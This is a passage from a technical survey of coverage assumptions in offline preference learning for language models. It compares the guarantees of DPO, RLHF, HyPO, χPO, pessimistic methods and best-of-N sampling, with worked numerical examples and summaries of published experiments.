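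| Policies considered | Constant in the three-output example | Constant when the rarest output has probability 10^(−470) |
|---|---|---|
| Every policy | 1,000 | 10^470 |
| Every policy within 10 nats | 1,000 | about 10^468 |
| Tilts by rewards from −1 to 1, β = 0.2 | 957 | about 22,000 |

In the three-output example, the ball excludes no policies, because even the policy that always gives the rare output has a KL divergence of only 6.9 nats. The restriction to tilts also makes little difference in this example, but it matters when outputs are extremely rare, as most possible responses of a language model are.

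The contrast between DPO and RLHF still holds in this form. If the third output of the counterexample has a reference probability of 10^(−470), exact RLHF gives it a probability of at most about 2 × 10^(−466), while a DPO policy that fits the data equally well can give it 15% or more. But the guarantee for RLHF is still weak. With a factor of 22,000, guaranteeing a loss below 0.1 requires a mean squared reward error of about 2 × 10^(−11). The guarantee also assumes exact maximisation.

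The local condition comes from Chang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF*. Their algorithm starts some generations from partial responses in the dataset instead of from the prompt alone. They bound how far its true reward can fall below that of any policy the reference model covers. Although they label the assumption single-policy concentrability, part of it concerns every policy whose next-token distribution stays within a given KL divergence of the reference model's after every partial response. This ball of policies can become large, because its radius in their theorem grows with the number of training iterations, though it shrinks as the KL penalty gets stronger.

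They then choose the iterations and the penalty to reach a target accuracy. For 53-token responses, a total reward of at most 1 and a target loss of 0.1, their formula gives a radius of about 10^12 nats per token, even if the comparator's largest ratio at any single step is only e. A ball of that size contains every policy unless some token has a probability below exp(−10^12), so at those settings the local assumption amounts to all-policy coverage. They describe the number of samples as growing polynomially with the desired accuracy, but this leaves out the growth of the coverage constant as the ball expands.

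### A loss that shrinks with the squared error

Song and colleagues' bound is proportional to the root mean squared reward error, which shrinks as one over the square root of the number of preference pairs. Reaching a loss of g therefore takes a number of pairs proportional to C²/g², where C is the coverage constant. Zhao and colleagues reduce this to C/(βg), which is an improvement when β is larger than g/C. With C = 1,000, β = 0.2 and g = 0.1, C²/g² is 100 million and C/(βg) is 50,000, ignoring other factors.

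Their proof keeps a term that the earlier one throws away. The earlier argument treats the two reward errors, under π* and under π̂, as separate quantities that might add up. Yet the penalised objective is smooth and has its peak at π*, so a small error in the reward moves the policy a short way along a nearly flat surface. Zhao and colleagues show that

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ (1/β) E_f[(r̂ − r*)²],

where E_f averages over the outputs of a policy between the two, the tilt by some weighted average of r* and r̂. The error now enters squared, and the proof changes distribution once, for the intermediate policy.

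Suppose the learned reward in the three-output example is too high by 0.1 on the rare output and correct elsewhere. The largest density ratio is 66 for the exact tilt and 104 for the returned policy. With these two ratios, Song and colleagues' argument bounds the loss by 0.37. Zhao and colleagues' inequality bounds it by 0.005, and the actual loss is 0.002. The smooth peak also explains why a strong penalty helps, since the same reward error moves the policy less when β is larger.

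Zhao and colleagues' result under local coverage comes with a condition on the data. Half or some other fixed share of the labelled pairs must come from an intermediate policy that they train on the first batch. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* obtains the same rate from a fixed dataset and gives explicit constants. For rewards between 0 and R, its bound on the loss is

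(C/β) × 128 e^(4R) R² × log(M/δ)/n,

where n is the number of pairs, M the number of candidate reward functions and δ the allowed probability of failure. With R = 1, β = 0.2, the tilt bound of 148 for C, and log(M/δ) = 10, a guaranteed loss of 0.1 takes about 520 million pairs. The exponential in R arises because raters' choices become nearly deterministic when reward gaps are large, and a choice that everyone makes the same way reveals little about the size of the gap. The constants are probably loose. Even so, the improved rate does not turn the theorem into a practical guide to dataset size.

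### Forward KL and several reference models

The forward KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π), can be estimated from reference model samples alone, which makes it an attractive penalty for offline training. The multiple-reference paper defines local coverage in the same way for this divergence, using the ball of policies whose forward KL is at most ρ. This ball is even less restrictive. A policy that copies the reference model with probability 1 − q and otherwise gives some fixed output has a forward KL of at most −log(1 − q), however rare that output is under the reference model. With ρ equal to one nat, such a policy can give an output of reference probability 10^(−470) about 63% of the time.

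Nor do bounded rewards help. Maximising E_π[r] − β KL(π_ref ‖ π) gives the policy

π(y) = β π_ref(y)/(c − r(y)),

where the constant c exceeds the highest reward and makes the probabilities sum to one. In the three-output example, c is about 1.0003, and the rare output receives 78% of the probability, compared with 6.6% under the usual tilt. Its density ratio is 780. If the rare output were a million times rarer, its share would still be about 78%, since the rewards and probabilities of the other two outputs determine how much probability is left over. The exp(R/β) bound therefore belongs to the reverse KL and has no counterpart here.

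Song and colleagues also show that DPO does not control the forward KL. In their example, the implicit reward is too high by n on a single output, which has reference probability 1/n⁴. The mean squared error is only 1/n², but the forward KL grows in proportion to n/β. For n = 100, β = 0.2 and rewards between 0 and 1, the error is 0.0001 and the forward KL is more than 470 nats. The reverse KL is about 18 nats, because the resulting policy almost always gives that output, whose reference probability is one in 100 million.

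With several reference models, the choice of divergence determines which outputs they jointly cover. A weighted sum of reverse KL penalties is equivalent to a single penalty relative to the models' normalised weighted geometric mean. With forward KL penalties, the equivalent reference is their weighted average. If two equally weighted models give an output probabilities of 0.01 and 10^(−8), the average is 0.005, while the geometric mean is 10^(−5) before normalisation, which can only raise it. An output that one model never produces has zero probability under the geometric mean, but it has positive probability under the average if another model produces it.

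The all-policy constant for the geometric mean is at most the weighted geometric mean of the models' own constants, so adding a reference with poor coverage can worsen the overall coverage. The theorem also assumes that the preference pairs come from this combined distribution. Sampling from an arithmetic average is easy, since one can pick a model at random and generate the response from it. Exact sampling from the geometric mean is harder because its normalising constant is a sum over all possible responses. Multiplying and renormalising the models' probabilities token by token generally produces a different distribution.

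### Controlling the KL in practice

If DPO fails because nothing limits its reverse KL, adding a limit should help. Song and colleagues' hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO) does this. It trains on stored preference pairs with the DPO loss, and at each step it also samples responses from the current policy to estimate the reverse KL. These samples need no labels or reward model. Ideally, HyPO would exclude every policy with a reverse KL above 2R′/β, but R′ is unknown for DPO, so it instead adds the KL to the loss with a weight that developers must tune.

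For the version with a strict KL limit, Song and colleagues prove a bound of O(C_loc √ε), as for RLHF. Unlike in RLHF, the policies cannot be restricted to bounded tilts, because HyPO still uses DPO's unbounded implicit reward. A HyPO policy within 10 nats of the reference model could be the one that gives 0.9% of its probability to the output of reference probability 10^(−470), and the constant in the theorem is then about 10^468. The limit still provides a modest but useful guarantee. A KL of at most 2R′/β means a penalty of at most 2R′, so the loss cannot exceed 4R′ if the true reward also lies between −R′ and R′, whereas DPO's loss has no such bound when support is incomplete.

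Song and colleagues tested HyPO on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts and summaries, using Pythia, a family of open language models. They trained each method for one pass through the preference data and used GPT-4 to judge 600 summaries. Chang and colleagues had used the same task and the larger Pythia model to compare DPO with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the most widely used reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. The table gives means over three random seeds.

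| Source | Parameters | Method | Win rate | KL from reference model (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | 1.4 billion | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Song and colleagues | 1.4 billion | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Song and colleagues | 2.8 billion | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Song and colleagues | 2.8 billion | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |
| Chang and colleagues | 2.8 billion | DPO | 52.6% | 37.3 |
| Chang and colleagues | 2.8 billion | PPO | 62.3% | 16.3 |

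HyPO clearly reduced the KL, by 18 nats in the smaller model and 20 in the larger, with standard deviations across seeds of at most about 4. It also stayed closer to the reference model when training continued for five passes through the data. The gain in win rate is fairly convincing for the larger model. For the smaller model, the gain is 4.3 points, but each method has a standard deviation of about 2.5, and three seeds are too few to establish the gain firmly.

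Chang and colleagues' DPO model had a higher win rate and a lower KL than the HyPO model of the same size. The two papers may differ in tuning and other details, so their results are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that better tuning of DPO might achieve as much as HyPO's extra term. HyPO also took four to five hours to train, while DPO took one to two.

Song and colleagues also report gains over DPO on chat benchmarks with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 30.7% for HyPO and 28.4% for DPO. In that experiment, however, they also added a response-length penalty to HyPO, so the KL term may not explain the whole gain.

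None of these experiments measures coverage directly, but the KL values give a lower bound on it. The logarithm of a mean is at least the mean of the logarithms, so a policy's average coverage coefficient is at least e^KL. For HyPO, this lower bound is about 6 × 10^11 in the smaller model and 2 × 10^21 in the larger. For Chang and colleagues' PPO model, it is about 10^7. Performance bounds proportional to these constants would be vacuous at any reward error that developers could hope to achieve, yet the models improved. The results fit the prediction that sampling from the policy helps control the KL, but they don't establish whether local coverage is the reason for better summaries. Song and colleagues say they have not shown the local condition to be necessary for RLHF, and they take HyPO's shortfall relative to PPO as a sign that coverage may not explain all of RLHF's advantage.

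Swamy and colleagues agree that DPO's weak control of the KL contributes to the gap between online and offline training, but argue that it cannot be the whole cause. In their main experiment, also on TL;DR with Pythia models, they trained a reward model on the stored preference data and sampled 25 summaries per prompt from the policy. They paired the highest- and lowest-scoring summaries for each prompt and trained on these new pairs with the DPO loss. This online version won more comparisons than the offline version, although both used the same optimiser, hyperparameters and form of regularisation.

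In one control, Swamy and colleagues replaced the standard TL;DR preferences, which compare summaries from many different policies, with pairs sampled only from the reference model. One round of online training from the reference model then did no better than offline DPO. This would be expected if a mismatch between the data and the reference model had caused part of the original gap, but they attribute it to both methods learning from the same kind of samples. A further online round, starting from the DPO policy, still improved the win rate. Their preferred explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, so a reward model learns more from the same comparisons than a policy does.

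## Coverage of a single target policy

For ordinary language models, the all-policy and local coverage constants are enormous. Single-policy coverage concerns only one policy, either the exact tilt or another comparator named in the theorem, so the training method has to limit how far the returned policy strays. Until the last part of this section, J(π) is the expected true reward of π, without a penalty.

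### The average and worst-case coefficients

For a policy π with density ratio w, the average coefficient C is the mean ratio, E_π[w], or one plus the χ²-divergence, and the worst-case coefficient C∞ is the largest ratio. With several prompts, C is an average over them and C∞ is a maximum. The two coefficients and the KL divergence always satisfy

KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ log C ≤ log C∞.

All three are equal when the ratio is constant over the outputs π produces. For example, if the reference model solves a problem one time in five, and π is the reference model restricted to correct answers, then C and C∞ are both 5 and the KL is log 5.

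In other cases, C∞ and C can be very far apart. Suppose that β = 0.01 and that one output, with a reference probability of 10^(−87), has a reward of 1 while all others have a reward of 0. The tilt multiplies that output's probability by e^100, so C∞ is about 10^43, but the output remains so rare that C is only 1.7. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, make the same point about softmax policies in general, whose worst-case coefficient can be exponentially large while the average one stays small. The KL and C can also be very far apart. The policy from the previous section that gives 0.9% of its probability to an output of reference probability 10^(−470) has a KL of 10 nats and a C of about 10^466.

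The coefficients also have different practical uses. The average size of the reward error on π's outputs is at most √C times the root mean squared error on the reference model's outputs. Rejection sampling, which accepts each reference output y with probability w(y)/C∞, takes C∞ reference samples on average to produce one exact sample from π.

### Greedy and pessimistic learning

A greedy learner returns the policy with the highest learned reward. Its loss can be as large as the sum of the reward errors under the comparator and the returned policy. Maximising the learned reward favours outputs whose reward is overestimated, so the proof requires a small coverage coefficient for every policy the learner might return.

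Pessimism removes the second error. Suppose each output has an error bar b(y), with |r̂(y) − r*(y)| ≤ b(y), and the learner maximises E_π[r̂ − b]. The lower estimate r̂ − b never exceeds the true reward, so the returned policy's true reward is at least E_π̂[r̂ − b], which is at least E_π[r̂ − b] for any comparator π. Hence

J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ E_π[r* − r̂ + b] ≤ 2 E_π[b].

The bound on how far the learner falls short of a comparator policy depends only on the uncertainty in the comparator's estimated value. If the reference model covers the comparator well, the learner does nearly as well as the comparator, however poorly the reference model covers other policies.

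In the three-output example, suppose raters score 1,000 sampled outputs directly, of which 900 are common, 99 uncommon and one rare. Let the error bar be one over the square root of the count, which gives 0.03, 0.10 and 1. The learned rewards are 0, 0.5 and 1, but this time the rare output's true reward is 0. The greedy learner always gives the rare output and gets a reward of 0. The pessimistic scores are −0.03, 0.40 and 0, so the pessimistic learner always gives the uncommon output and gets 0.5. If the rare output's true reward were 1, the pessimistic learner would still give the uncommon output. This is consistent with the guarantee, since the bound for that comparator is 2.

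Counting how often each response appears in the data does not work for language models, because almost every possible response appears once or never. Huang and colleagues say that earlier pessimistic methods for preference data either work only for simple policies, such as those linear in known features, or cannot be implemented faithfully in a large model. They look instead for a penalty that developers can compute from the policy and the reference model alone.

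### Why the KL penalty is too weak

Such a penalty can replace error bars if it grows at least as fast as the possible reward error under the policy. That error can be as large as √(Cε²), where ε² is the mean squared reward error under π_ref. The KL penalty does not meet this condition, because a policy can have a large C and only a modest KL divergence from π_ref.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the consequences with an example that has four outputs and n preference pairs. A safe output has reference probability 1/2 and reward 1/2. Two rare outputs have probability 1/(2n) each, and a fourth output, with reward 0, has the remaining probability. The learner knows that one rare output has reward 1 and the other has reward 0, but not which. For large n, there is a 14% chance that the data include neither rare output. Both possible reward functions then fit the data equally well, and the learner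 may pick the wrong one.

The policy that always gives the safe output has a C of only 2, so a good method should be able to match its reward of 0.5. With n = 1,000 and β = 0.05, the KL-regularised policy gives the bad rare output 96% of the time and has an expected reward of 0.02. The safe output's probability falls from 50% to 4%, and the fourth output's falls almost to zero, so every response in the dataset, preferred or not, becomes less likely. Several groups have observed this pattern when training with DPO.

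A larger β reduces the loss in this example. At β = 0.145 it is only 0.03, and with the best β it shrinks roughly as 1/√n, which is as fast as one could hope. The four outputs alone therefore do not prove that KL regularisation fails at every strength. To prove this, Huang and colleagues add a second prompt, on which an output with reference probability 1/2 is better than the rest by about 0.35/log n. A β large enough to prevent the failure on the first prompt is too large to exploit this small gap on the second. With a million pairs, even the best β leaves an average loss of about 0.006, and the loss shrinks only as 1/log n, so squaring the number of pairs would only halve it.

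This worst-case argument requires a reward class in which unseen outputs must be either excellent or worthless, and a learner that breaks a tie the wrong way. But reward models do extrapolate to unseen responses, and the example shows that tuning β cannot always compensate for that extrapolation.

### Regularising with the χ²-divergence

The natural alternative is to penalise C itself. Let π̂ maximise E_π[r̂] − (β/2)C, where C is the coefficient of the policy being scored, and write C(π) and C(π̂) for the coefficients of the comparator and the returned policy. Applying the change-of-distribution inequality to both policies gives

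J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ √(C(π)ε²) + (β/2)C(π) + [√(C(π̂)ε²) − (β/2)C(π̂)].

The bracket contains everything that depends on the returned policy π̂. Its first term grows with the square root of C(π̂), and the second, which is subtracted, grows in proportion to C(π̂). The bracket therefore cannot exceed ε²/(2β), however badly the reference model covers π̂. Setting β = ε/√C(π) makes the whole bound 2√(C(π)ε²). With a KL penalty in the bracket, the terms do not cancel in this way. This argument simplifies Huang and colleagues' proof, which works with reward differences between pairs.

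The penalty changes the shape of the best policy. Under KL regularisation the density ratio grows exponentially with reward. Under the χ² penalty it is

w(y) = max{0, (r̂(y) − λ)/β},

with λ chosen to make the probabilities sum to one, so the ratio grows only linearly. In the three-output example with the true rewards, β = 0.082 gives the same expected reward as the exact tilt, 0.33. The largest ratio is 12.6 instead of 66, and C is 4.4 instead of 7.4. The new policy earns more of its reward from the uncommon output and gives the rare one 1.3% of its probability, down from 6.6%.

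One could train this policy with reinforcement learning, but Huang and colleagues prefer a method like DPO, which needs a formula for the reward in terms of the policy. The χ² formula sets some probabilities to exactly zero, and from a zero one cannot recover the reward. They therefore add a KL term, which keeps every probability positive. The result is χ²-preference optimisation (χPO). Where DPO's loss uses β log w, χPO uses βφ(w), with the link function

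φ(w) = w + log w.

χPO also clips the difference between the two outputs' implicit rewards at twice the assumed reward range. For rare outputs that the policy wants to favour, the extra w matters a great deal. At β = 0.05, raising an output's implicit reward by 1 from a ratio of 1 takes the ratio to about 18 under χPO, and to about 485 million under DPO. On the two-prompt problem with a million pairs, χPO with β = 0.001 has an average loss of about 0.00006 in the same unlucky case, a hundredth of what the best KL-regularised policy loses.

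### What the χPO guarantee assumes

Let R be an upper limit on the true reward, which is never negative, |Π| the number of policies in the class, δ the allowed probability of failure and L = log(|Π|/δ). Huang and colleagues prove that, for every comparator at once and up to a numerical constant,

J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ V e^(2R) √(CL/n) + βC + V² e^(4R) L/(βn).

V bounds the implicit reward differences, as explained below. The second term is the error from being too cautious, and the third is the error from trusting the reward too much. With the best β for a given comparator, the first term determines the rate, so the number of pairs needed is proportional to C. Choosing that β requires knowing C, and the paper gives no method for estimating it from data. If C is unknown, setting β in proportion to 1/√n still works for every comparator, but √C in the bound becomes C.

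The theorem assumes that raters follow the Bradley-Terry model and that both outputs in each pair come from π_ref. It also assumes that the policy class contains the best policy under the combined χ² and KL penalty, and that for every policy in the class, the implicit rewards of any two outputs differ by at most V.

The limit V restricts every policy in the class to density ratios of roughly V/β or less, which amounts to all-policy coverage. Huang and colleagues reply that bounded rewards lead to such a class automatically, since the best χ²-regularised policy has a ratio of at most about 1 + R/β. They are right that the theorem is still not trivial, because with β proportional to 1/√n, the limit on the ratio grows as √n, and an ordinary all-policy argument would give a loss of order n^(−1/4), compared with n^(−1/2) for theirs. The same argument gives no useful guarantee for DPO in the worst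 case, because a class that contains the exact tilt may need ratios of e^(R/β).

The theorem is useful for showing how the loss depends on coverage, but developers cannot use it to decide how much data to collect. A model with a billion 16-bit parameters has a log |Π| of up to 11 billion. With R = 1, V = 2 and C = 10, and ignoring the numerical constant, guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.1 would take about 2 × 10^15 preference pairs. Counting policies this way surely exaggerates the difficulty. The conference version of the paper describes χPO as "a new theoretical algorithm".

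### The summarisation experiment

Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on TL;DR, starting from a Pythia model with a billion parameters. GPT-4o judged the summaries against a baseline. The table gives mean win rates over three seeds, with standard errors.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% ± 1.3 | 55.8% ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% ± 0.6 | 50.3% ± 0.8 |
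| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% ± 1.6 | 38.0% ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% ± 1.6 | 14.7% ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% ± 2.3 | 3.4% ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% ± 0.8 | 0.5% ± 0.2 |

DPO and χPO perform indistinguishably at DPO's usual setting of β = 0.05 and one pass over the data, which also gives the best results for both. χPO is more robust to poor settings. With a weak penalty, DPO's win rate falls sharply, while χPO's stays above 50%. χPO also stays closer to the reference model in KL for the same β.

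Some of this arises because the same β means a stronger penalty in χPO, which has an extra term. The lower half of the table therefore partly compares a regularised method with a nearly unregularised one. Longer training at β = 0.05 is a fairer test. χPO still leads there by 6 to 10 points, though it too declines by the fourth pass. The paper says that χPO is robust over two orders of magnitude of β, but the values in the table differ only by a factor of ten. The evaluation, which the paper calls preliminary, uses a single task and one small model, so it does not support much stronger conclusions.

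### Adding a supervised term to DPO

Several groups have tried to make DPO pessimistic by adding a supervised fine-tuning (SFT) term, which favours policies that keep high probability on the reference model's outputs. The derivation of this method, DPO+SFT, starts from a sound principle, which is to evaluate each policy under the least favourable reward function that fits the data well, and choose the policy that does best. Since this is hard to compute, the derivation swaps the order. It first finds the reward function under which the best policy does worst, then returns that function's tilt.

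The swap is valid if the class of reward functions is convex, meaning that it contains the average of any two of its members. The corresponding class of policies must then contain the normalised geometric mean of any two of its members. A class of neural networks with a fixed architecture is not convex.

Huang and colleagues use the same two-prompt problem to prove that the guarantee can fail without convexity. If the data include neither rare output, the two reward functions tie, and DPO+SFT may return the tilt of the wrong one. The SFT term doesn't break the tie, because both tilts give the reference model's outputs the same average log probability. If the class also contained the average of the two functions, DPO+SFT would select it. Each rare output would have a reward of 1/2, no better than the safe one, so the policy would not favour it.

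This objection to the published proofs is fair, but it is weaker as a prediction about practice. The counterexample uses a class of exactly two reward functions, whereas a large network that can represent two reward functions can often come close to their average as well.

### Preferences without a reward

All of this assumes the Bradley-Terry model, in which each output has its own reward. Real preferences can be cyclic, with people preferring a to b, b to c and c to a. The usual target is then a minimax winner, a policy that maximizes its win rate against its toughest opponent. Huang and colleagues prove that covering such a policy is not enough to learn it. They construct two problems, each with a minimax winner whose C∞ is at most 2, such that every algorithm does badly on at least one of them, however much data it has.

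A smaller example shows why. Suppose the reference model produces outputs a and b equally often and never produces c, and that raters are indifferent between a and b. In one world, they prefer a to c 75% of the time and always prefer c to b. In the other, a and b swap roles. Always giving a is a minimax winner in the first world, and always giving b is a minimax winner in the second. Both policies have a C∞ of 2, but the data have the same distribution in both worlds. The policy with the best worst-case result across the two worlds gives each output a third of the time, and in either world some opponent beats it in 58% of comparisons.

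When preferences come from a reward function, the quality of a covered policy doesn't depend on unseen outputs, but under general preferences the policy might lose to one of them. Huang and colleagues recover a guarantee with a version of χPO that trains against its own earlier policies, but the guarantee requires that every policy have a nearly best opponent that is well covered.

### What each coefficient buys in best-of-N sampling

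In best-of-N sampling, a developer leaves the reference model alone, draws N responses to a prompt and returns the one with the highest learned reward. Huang, Block and colleagues, three of whom also worked on χPO, use it to separate the two coefficients. They take the reward model as given, with a mean squared error of ε² on the reference model's responses to that prompt. They first prove a limit on every method. For any C of at least 16 that some policy can attain, there is a problem on which the method loses at least

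(1/4) √(Cε²)

relative to a comparator whose coefficient is at most C. The simplified χ² bound above, 2√(Cε²), is within a factor of eight of this limit.

Best-of-N multiplies any response's probability by at most N, so its own worst-case coefficient is at most N and its reward error is at most √(Nε²). But N must be large enough for the draws to include responses as good as the comparator's. If C∞ is finite, N draws fail to simulate the comparator with probability at most e^(−N/C∞), so N only needs to exceed C∞ by a logarithmic factor. The loss is then of order √(C∞ε²), up to logarithmic factors.

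If we know only that C is small, the comparator may get some of its reward from responses with very large ratios. Its chance of producing a response with a ratio above N is at most C/N, which falls much more slowly than the exponential. Balancing C/N against √(Nε²) gives a loss of order (Cε²)^(1/3), or ε^(2/3) for fixed C. Huang, Block and colleagues prove that best-of-N cannot improve on ε^(2/3) in general, even with the ideal N.

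Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, samples from the χ²-regularised policy without training. It draws N responses, uses their scores to estimate λ, and accepts responses with probability proportional to max{0, r̂ − λ}. This takes about R/β draws, whereas sampling the exact tilt the same way can take e^(R/β). The next table compares the rates for rewards between 0 and 1, ε = 0.001 and a coefficient of 10, ignoring constants and logarithms.

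| Method | Assumption | Order of loss | Loss | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | C = 10 | (Cε²)^(1/3) | 0.022 | 460 |
| Best-of-N | C∞ = 10 | √(C∞ε²) | 0.003 | 10 |
| InferenceTimePessimism | C = 10 | √(Cε²) | 0.003 | 3,200 |

Best-of-N is the most efficient option when C∞ is small. But if C∞ were a million and C were still 10, the bound in the second row would be 1, which is vacuous, while the other two bounds would not change.

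The two methods also respond differently to extra computation. Suppose again that the reward model gives the rare output in the three-output example a reward of 1, although its true reward is 0. Best-of-10 has an expected true reward of 0.32, best-of-50 reaches 0.47, and best-of-1,000 falls to 0.18 because its samples usually include the rare output. With β = 0.05, the expected true reward of InferenceTimePessimism approaches about 0.49 as the number of samples grows.

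Huang, Block and colleagues tested both methods on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, among other tasks. They generated about 20,000 responses per problem and repeatedly drew subsets of 8,192. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy relative to the base model, for two base models and four reward models.

| Reward model | Phi-3-Mini, pessimism | Phi-3-Mini, best-of-N | Mistral-7B, pessimism | Mistral-7B, best-of-N |
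|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | +0.9 | −5.6 | +4.2 | −12.1 |
| GEMMA-RM | +5.6 | +4.1 | +25.4 | +22.5 |
| LLAMA-RM | +12.0 | +12.1 | +57.3 | +58.3 |
| ARMO-RM | +12.4 | +13.1 | +53.2 | +63.7 |

With OASST, the smallest reward model, best-of-N made both base models perform worse than no selection, and pessimism prevented this. With ARMO-RM on Mistral-7B, best-of-N beat pessimism by more than ten points, with standard errors of about 2. The comparison favours pessimism because the researchers chose the best β for it but fixed N for best-of-N. They report that the two perform similarly when N is also tuned.

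They attribute the similarity to the tasks, where each answer is either right or wrong. The reference model restricted to correct answers has a constant density ratio on those answers, so C and C∞ are equal, and best-of-N is already nearly optimal in that case. (They describe the comparator as uniform over correct answers, but the equality holds for the restricted reference model.) They expect a larger gap when graders also assess the reasoning, but leave that experiment to future work.

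### Fast rates for the KL-penalised objective

The results so far measure a policy by its true reward. If the objective instead keeps the KL penalty, as in the first section, the natural comparator is the exact tilt π*. For this objective, Zhao and colleagues obtained a loss proportional to 1/n under a broad coverage condition, as described in the previous section. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, replace that condition with one on π* alone. Their method subtracts an error bar from the learned reward and returns the exact tilt of the result.

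The 2024 bound on the loss was (1/β) times the mean squared reward error under some policy between π* and π̂. If r̂ never exceeds r*, then moving from π* towards π̂ takes probability away from the outputs with the largest errors. The mean squared error is therefore highest under π*, and the loss is at most

(1/β) E_π*[(r̂ − r*)²].

The direction of the reward model's error matters. In the three-output example with β = 0.2, this expression is 0.33 whether the model underrates or overrates the rare output by 1. The actual loss is 0.013 when the model underrates the output and 0.44, above the bound, when it overrates it.

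Zhao, Ji and colleagues also prove that the data requirement must grow at least in proportion to C∞/β. Their upper bound uses a different coefficient, which takes account of how reward functions generalise between outputs, so the two do not quite match. Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, close the gap for the case of S prompts and A possible outputs with separate rewards, scored directly. Up to logarithms, the best achievable worst-case loss is the smaller of

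SAC∞/(βn) and √(SAC∞/n).

The first is smaller when regularisation is strong, and the second is smaller when it is weak. For the three-output example with β = 0.2 and 100,000 scores, they are 0.01 and 0.04. At β = 0.01, the tilt nearly always gives the rare output and C∞ rises to 1,000. The values become 3 and 0.17, so the fast rate no longer helps. Ji and colleagues note that an earlier method achieves the 1/n rate without pessimism, but with an extra factor of e^(1/β), which is about 485 million at β = 0.05.

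*Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) extends the 1/n rate to the forward KL, again using pessimism. Zhao, Ji and colleagues need neither pessimism nor any coverage assumption for the χ²-divergence and other divergences with strong enough curvature. If the penalty is β/2 times the χ²-divergence, a short calculation bounds the penalised loss by ε²/(2β), where ε² is the error under the reference model, so the proof never changes distribution. Poor coverage still does harm because it lowers the comparator's penalised score.

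These results are compatible with the claim that KL regularisation is too weak. Huang and colleagues seek a true reward close to that of any well-covered policy, while the fast rates concern the penalised objective and assume that the tilt is well covered. In the four-output problem with n = 1,000 and β = 0.05, the always-safe policy has a coefficient of 2, but the exact tilt gives the good rare output 96% of the time and has a C∞ of about 1,900, so the fast-rate theorem gives no useful guarantee. Competing on true reward generally requires a small β, which also slows the optimal rate for the penalised objective to 1/√n.

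The fast-rate methods for the reverse KL that avoid the exponential factor also get their pessimism from error bars, not from the KL penalty. Ji and colleagues' algorithm assigns an unseen output a reward of −1. Given direct scores in the four-output problem, it would give the safe output nearly all the probability, even with a KL penalty. The weakness that Huang and colleagues identify therefore arises when KL regularisation is the only safeguard. Count-based error bars work only when outputs recur, so a language model would need error bars that carry over from one response to similar ones.

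## Coverage measured through features and reward errors

Density-ratio coefficients account for every possible reward error, including an error on a single response. Few reward models can make such an isolated error. If a model scores responses by features they share, an error on an unseen response usually comes with errors on similar responses in the data, which training would have reduced. A response that never appears in the data can therefore count as covered. Coverage requires only that any reward function in the model's class with a small error under the data also has a small error under the target policy.

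### Linear rewards

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) defines this condition for linear rewards, r(y) = θ·φ(y), where φ(y) is a known list of d features and θ is an unknown list of weights. In a language model, the features are usually the activations just before the final layer.

A comparison between y and y′ depends on θ only through the difference φ(y) − φ(y′). Let Σ_D be the average over the data of (φ(y) − φ(y′))(φ(y) − φ(y′))ᵀ, a matrix that records how much paired outputs differ in each direction of feature space. The coverage coefficient of a policy π is

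K_lin = ‖Σ_D^(−1/2) (E_π[φ(y)] − v)‖,

where v is a fixed reference vector. This is the distance from v to the policy's average features, measured relative to the spread of the data in each direction. It is infinite if getting from v to those features requires moving in a direction in which no pair differs. The choice of v matters because comparisons reveal only differences. If two outputs have features (1, 1) and (1, 0), no comparison involves the first feature, and the coefficient of the first output is infinite for v = 0. With v = (1, 0), it is at most 1. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data.

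The pessimistic method of Zhu and colleagues loses at most about K_lin √(d/n) relative to the target policy, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward range. Here d is the number of features and n is the number of pairs. With 4,096 features, K_lin = 10 and rewards between −1 and 1, guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.1 takes about a billion pairs, ignoring numerical constants. Pessimism can still be necessary when outputs share features. Zhu and colleagues construct a linear problem with four outputs in which the greedy policy's expected loss is at least 0.1 regardless of the amount of data, while the pessimistic policy's loss shrinks as 1/√n.

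A related measure, the relative condition number, compares two feature covariance matrices, one for the target policy and one for the data. It is the smallest κ for which

E_π[(u·φ(y))²] ≤ κ E_ref[(u·φ(y))²]

in every direction u. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025) adapts it to RLHF, and *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) uses feature coverage for models that generate their own training data. *A Tutorial* (2025) explains a stricter condition, that the smallest eigenvalue of the data's covariance matrix is not too small, so that the data vary in every direction. If no feature vector is longer than 1, κ is then at most one over that eigenvalue for every policy. With 4,096 features, this limit is at best 4,096, compared with an all-policy density ratio of 10^470 for 100-token responses. A single direction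 in which the data hardly vary would make it much larger.

### General reward classes

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, extend the idea to any class G of reward functions, including neural networks. For a candidate reward r, let g = r* − r be its error. If both outputs in each pair come from π_ref, their coefficient is

K = the largest value, over r in G, of (E_π[g] − E_ref[g]) / √(E_ref[(g(y) − g(y′))²]),

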